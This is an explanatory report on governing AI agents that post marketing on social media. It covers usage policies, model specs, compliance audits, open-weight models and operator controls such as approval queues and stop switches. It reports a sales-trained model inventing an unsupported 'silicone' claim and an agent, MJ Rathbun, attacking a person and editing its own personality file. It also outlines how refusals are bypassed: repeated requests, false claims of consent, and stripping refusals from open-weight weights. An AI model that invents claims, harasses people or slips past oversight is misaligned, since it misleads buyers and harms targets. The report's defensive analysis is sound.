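Ordinary sales language can turn into a false claim by small steps. In El and Zou's sales experiment, models advertised a protective case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model didn't mention the case's material. After training on winning pitches, a model wrote of "high-quality materials", a phrase vague enough that the law usually tolerates it. After training on buyers' comments as well, it wrote of "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. The case may have been silicone, but US law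 expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and a language model's guess about what buyers would like to hear doesn't provide that basis.

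## What rules can be built into the agent and its supervision?

Courts, regulators and platforms mostly act after people have seen a post. A model developer can act earlier by training its model to refuse certain requests, and an operator can limit what its agent can publish. Advertising trade bodies publish codes that a company can turn into instructions for its agent.

### What model developers forbid their customers to do

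A usage policy is part of the contract between a model developer and its customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force in its current form since 12 November 2026, comes closest to listing the practices discussed here. It bans fake personas and accounts that mislead people about who is behind them, how many people share a view or whether they are talking to a human. Its examples are "sockpuppets, astroturfing, fake reviews, or bots that claim to be human". (A sockpuppet is an extra account run under a false identity.) The policy also bars customers from building or selling tools for such campaigns, which is stricter than the Federal Trade Commission's position when it set aside its order against Rytr.

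Agents that communicate directly with outsiders must disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. That wording suits a chatbot on a company's own website. A reply on Instagram isn't part of a chat with a clear start, and the operator doesn't control Instagram's interface, so a careful operator would put the disclosure in the reply itself.

Anthropic also forbids customers from using its models to get around other platforms' terms. If an agent running on Claude types uninvited replies into X's website to avoid the limit on X's API, its operator breaks its contracts with both X and Anthropic. An Anthropic help article archived in December 2025, *Using agents according to our usage policy*, also bans artificial likes and comments and reporting people in bulk.

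OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are less specific. They ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", as well as harassment and defamation, but don't mention reviews or astroturfing. OpenAI's guidance for users of its agent, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), explicitly forbids false reviews and testimonials, as well as concealing the role of AI. In February 2021, OpenAI told customers that they could not build tweet or Instagram generators at all, but its policies no longer include that ban.

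Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids customers from claiming that generated content was "created solely by a human, in order to deceive". The ban depends on intent, so it applies more clearly to an operator who tells an agent to lie than to one whose agent lies without being told to.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a human | Explicit ban, plus a duty to disclose | Explicit ban in its agent guidance | Ban if the purpose is to deceive |
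| Fake reviews | Explicit ban | Explicit ban in its agent guidance | General ban on deception |
| Fake supporters | Explicit ban | General ban on deceit | General ban on deception |
| Attacks on people | Ban on harassment and humiliation | Ban on harassment and defamation | Ban on harassment and insults |
| Spam | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Open political campaigning | No general ban | Ban | No general ban |

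None of the three policies bans engagement baiting, though OpenAI has tried to reduce something similar in its chatbot's own style. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it updated a model in March 2026 to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", a phrase Meta lists as clickbait. Operators can still ask for teasers.

### What developers want the model itself to do

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, whatever the customer has agreed to. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation".

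A new version followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the basic prohibitions unchanged. The additions include a rule against getting round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that may not praise its operator's product under a false name therefore should not ask another agent to do so.

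The new version also tells the model to support people who try to correct it or shut it down. But it now lets customers override the rule on side effects, under which an agent should avoid irreversible actions where it can and disclose those it takes. Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion that this changes little in practice. An operator who wants its agent to be careful should write that into its own instructions.

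Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* says that the company generally prefers good values to strict rules, and that clear rules make most sense where mistakes would be very damaging or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. It does have a firm rule about posing as a human. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it says Claude must never "deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". The LinkedIn agent Kyle Law would have broken this rule if it had run on Claude. It is less clear how the rule applies to Marta, the bakery's invented neighbour, if she leaves a comment and nobody asks what she is.

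### Do models follow these rules?

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The best outside figures come from *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 percent on Anthropic's published rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some rules that matter for social media campaigns, including the one against political manipulation.

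The two scores don't show which model is safer, because each company in effect wrote its own test, and less demanding rules would be easier to score well on. Both models are also out of date. Neither score measures how often a model refuses requests for fake reviews, sockpuppets or harassment, since the rules cover everything from honesty to tone. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec.

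In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the same person asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, so the refusal evidently hadn't stopped the larger effort.

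Many harmful campaigns consist of requests that give a model no reason to refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who looked for American men in their forties with medical jobs, partly by replying to their posts about golf. They used ChatGPT to make such messages more engaging. A friendly remark about golf looks harmless, and nothing in the request reveals that the sender plans to scam the recipient. A request for a fake review can look just as innocent if the operator claims to be a customer who needs help with the wording.

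An operator can also lie to the model about the circumstances. The Zurich researchers who tested AI arguments on Reddit used a model to profile users and falsely told it that those users had given informed consent.

An operator can also get past refusals by repeating the request. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of requests for a fake review, and each attempt is independent. An operator who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. A program can make those 20 attempts in under a minute. Refusals are therefore better at stopping an honest operator's agent from drifting towards a fake review than at stopping a dishonest operator who is determined to get one.

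Besides relying on refusals, developers can look at a customer's requests together, since 500 glowing reviews of one grinder, each in a different customer's voice, are much more suspicious than one. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes combining automated detection with human review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026 for violations of every kind. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among seven kinds of misuse, so the company does look for them. Neither source shows how many fake customers it misses.

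### Why the rules fail with modified open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, and many of the best open-weight models now come from China.

An operator who has a model's weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse. One method is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppress it. Neither method requires the developer's help, and both cost far less than training a model from scratch.

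The developer also has no account to close, and it can't notice the 500 reviews because the requests never pass through its servers. Some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, come with a licence that forbids fake reviews, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach, identify the operator and sue. Other popular models have permissive licences with no such condition.

Operators who remove a model's safeguards, as some of those linked to Iran, China and Israel reportedly did, are still subject to platform rules and any laws that can be enforced against them. So is a grinder company that downloads a model to save money, but the company is easier to hold accountable because it has a name, an address and customers. It can run an open-weight model responsibly, but it has to do the monitoring that a developer would otherwise do.

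### The advertising industry's codes

The International Chamber of Commerce, a worldwide business organisation, publishes an advertising code, and many national self-regulatory bodies base their own codes on it. It requires advertisers to make adverts recognisable as adverts and to use only genuine, verifiable testimonials. Since its 2024 revision, the code has also explicitly covered AI, and advertisers remain responsible for what they produce with it.

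Under the code, advertisers should not portray or refer to anyone, private or public, without permission. This is stricter than most laws, and would rule out the grinder company's jokes about a television chef even where a court would allow them.

In January 2026, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, published a framework under which advertisers disclose AI only where it could materially mislead people about whether something is authentic, who is speaking or what an advert depicts. An invented customer, for example, would need a label. The framework provides for visible labels and machine-readable information in the file. But it concerns the content of adverts, so it gives an operator little help in deciding how often its agent should contact strangers.

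Neither document is law. A self-regulatory body can publish a ruling against an advertiser, ask it to withdraw an advert, or refer it to a regulator, but an anonymous seller of fake customers has no reputation to protect.

### Controls the operator can set

An operator can write all these rules into the agent's prompt, but the agent may not follow them. The agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh despite an instruction not to be an asshole. It is safer to put the most important limits in the program that holds the account's password, because that program can block a prohibited message even if the model tries to send it. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit those limits the way Rathbun could edit its personality file.

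Approval should depend on the type of action. The program can let the agent publish checked product information without approval, but hold for approval any post that names a person, makes a new factual claim or answers a complaint. The agent should never open accounts, buy followers or write reviews, and the simplest safeguard is to give it no tools for doing so.

Rate limits should count messages per recipient as well as per hour. If an agent may send 30 replies a day, an hourly cap won't stop it from sending all 30 to the same customer. A company with several agents needs one count shared across them, or it will repeat iLands' mistake on a smaller scale.

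The same applies to the list of people not to contact. It should include everyone who has asked the company to stop, journalists and critics the company is in dispute with, and anyone who appears to be a child. The program should check the list just before sending, because someone may have opted out while a draft was waiting.

A stop switch has to withdraw the agent's access to the accounts, cancel all queued posts and preserve the logs. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because posts may already be in a scheduler and another agent may restart the conversation. Someone should be able to use the switch at night and at weekends, and should test it before the first emergency. The company can use the logs to find out what went wrong and as legal evidence.

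These controls are weaker if the agent's goal rewards what they forbid. An agent told to maximise replies will keep proposing insults, and the more it proposes, the more likely a tired reviewer is to approve one. The company could instead judge the agent by the share of customers' questions it answers correctly, how many people need to ask again and how many complain. The company should take these figures from its own records, not from the agent.

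Rewarding an agent for sales instead of engagement can still encourage falsehoods. In El and Zou's experiment, a model trained to win over buyers added an unsupported claim about silicone to its advert. Accuracy therefore works better as a condition for publishing than as part of the score, where enough sales could outweigh it.

### One day at the grinder company

Suppose the grinder company's agent runs labelled accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram, and an employee named Ines supervises it. The company sells in the United States and Europe, and X has approved its AI replies. On Tuesday the agent proposes seven things:

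| Proposal | Law | Platforms | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00: a tip to brush out the grinder once a week | Allows it if it is accurate | Allow it | Publish it |
| 9:30: an answer to a customer who asks on the company's page whether a part is dishwasher-safe | Allows it, but the company is responsible for mistakes | Allow it | Answer from the manual and disclose that it is an AI |
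| 11:00: a reply to a stranger on X whose old grinder has broken | Generally allows an honest reply that discloses the AI and the seller | X forbids it | Not send it |
| 13:00: a five-star review written as a buyer | Forbids it | Forbid it | Refuse and alert Ines |
| 14:30: a second account, posing as a home barista, that agrees with the company | Forbids it | Forbid it | Refuse and alert Ines |
| 16:00: a joke about a television chef's instant coffee | Depends on the wording and the place | X forbids an uninvited automated reply to her | Leave her out, or ask Ines |
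| 17:30: "Tag a friend who still buys ready-ground coffee" | Allows it | Usually leave it online, but Facebook shows it to fewer people | Suggest a better question |

The tip needs no approval if every fact in it comes from a list the company has checked. If the agent adds that weekly brushing doubles the life of the motor, the program should hold the post until someone finds the evidence. A second language model can compare drafts with the list, though the automated checker in El and Zou's study wrongly flagged some texts and missed problems in others.

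The customer's question is routine if the manual answers it. If the manual doesn't mention dishwashers, the agent should admit it doesn't know and pass the question to Ines. It should also send her any message about an injury, a refund or an electrical fault, even if its draft reply sounds confident.

The stranger with the broken grinder might welcome advice. Ines could write to him herself, and the agent could list a few posts like his for her each day.

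The fake review and the home barista are reasons for Ines to check the agent's goal. If someone has told it to raise the product's rating to 4.8 stars, it will probably suggest a similar trick again in different words. The agent could instead draft an invitation to leave a review, which the company would send to every buyer, not only those who seemed happy. A second account would be fine if it openly represented the company's repair service and did not pose as an independent admirer.

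The joke is the hardest case. Ines would have to judge whether it implies a fact about the chef, whether it uses the chef's name to sell grinders without her consent, and whether the audience would enjoy it. The agent can save Ines the trouble by leaving the chef out of the joke.

Whether to use "tag a friend" is a matter of judgement, because it breaks no law and is unlikely to make the company lose its account. The agent could instead ask which setting people use for filter coffee, provided someone in the product team reads the answers.

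### What human approval costs

Approval takes time, and some posts lose their value if they are delayed. If a customer asks at ten in the evening how to free a jammed grinder, the reply would have to wait until Ines starts work at nine, but the customer may want coffee at seven. In the Weibo study, prompt AI replies increased followers' comments more than slow ones did. Holding everything for review would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

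If the agent writes 60 drafts a day and Ines spends two minutes reviewing each, she needs two hours. If the program holds back only the 12 that name people, make new claims or respond to complaints, she needs 24 minutes and can read them properly.

A reviewer who sees hundreds of good drafts tends to expect the next one to be good. Suppose 2 percent of the agent's drafts contain a serious mistake. In a month of 22 working days, Ines would see 1,320 drafts, about 26 with such a mistake. If she rejected no drafts, she was probably not reading closely. But the company doesn't know the true error rate, so a month without rejections could also mean that the agent did well.

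The company can measure how often Ines catches mistakes by planting drafts with known mistakes, which the program will block even if she approves them. If she catches 14 out of 20, her detection rate is about 70 percent, and roughly eight of the 26 real mistakes would get through. The test works only if the planted mistakes resemble the real ones, because an obvious insult is much easier to catch than a wrong voltage.

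For high-risk advice, such as medical or legal recommendations, Anthropic requires customers to have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the output, with authority to change it. The same standard suits grinder adverts, though the rule doesn't cover them. Ines needs enough knowledge of the product to spot the wrong voltage and enough authority to reject a post that her manager hopes will be popular. She also needs a queue short enough to finish. If it grows too long, the program should slow the agent down, even if it then publishes less than a competitor.
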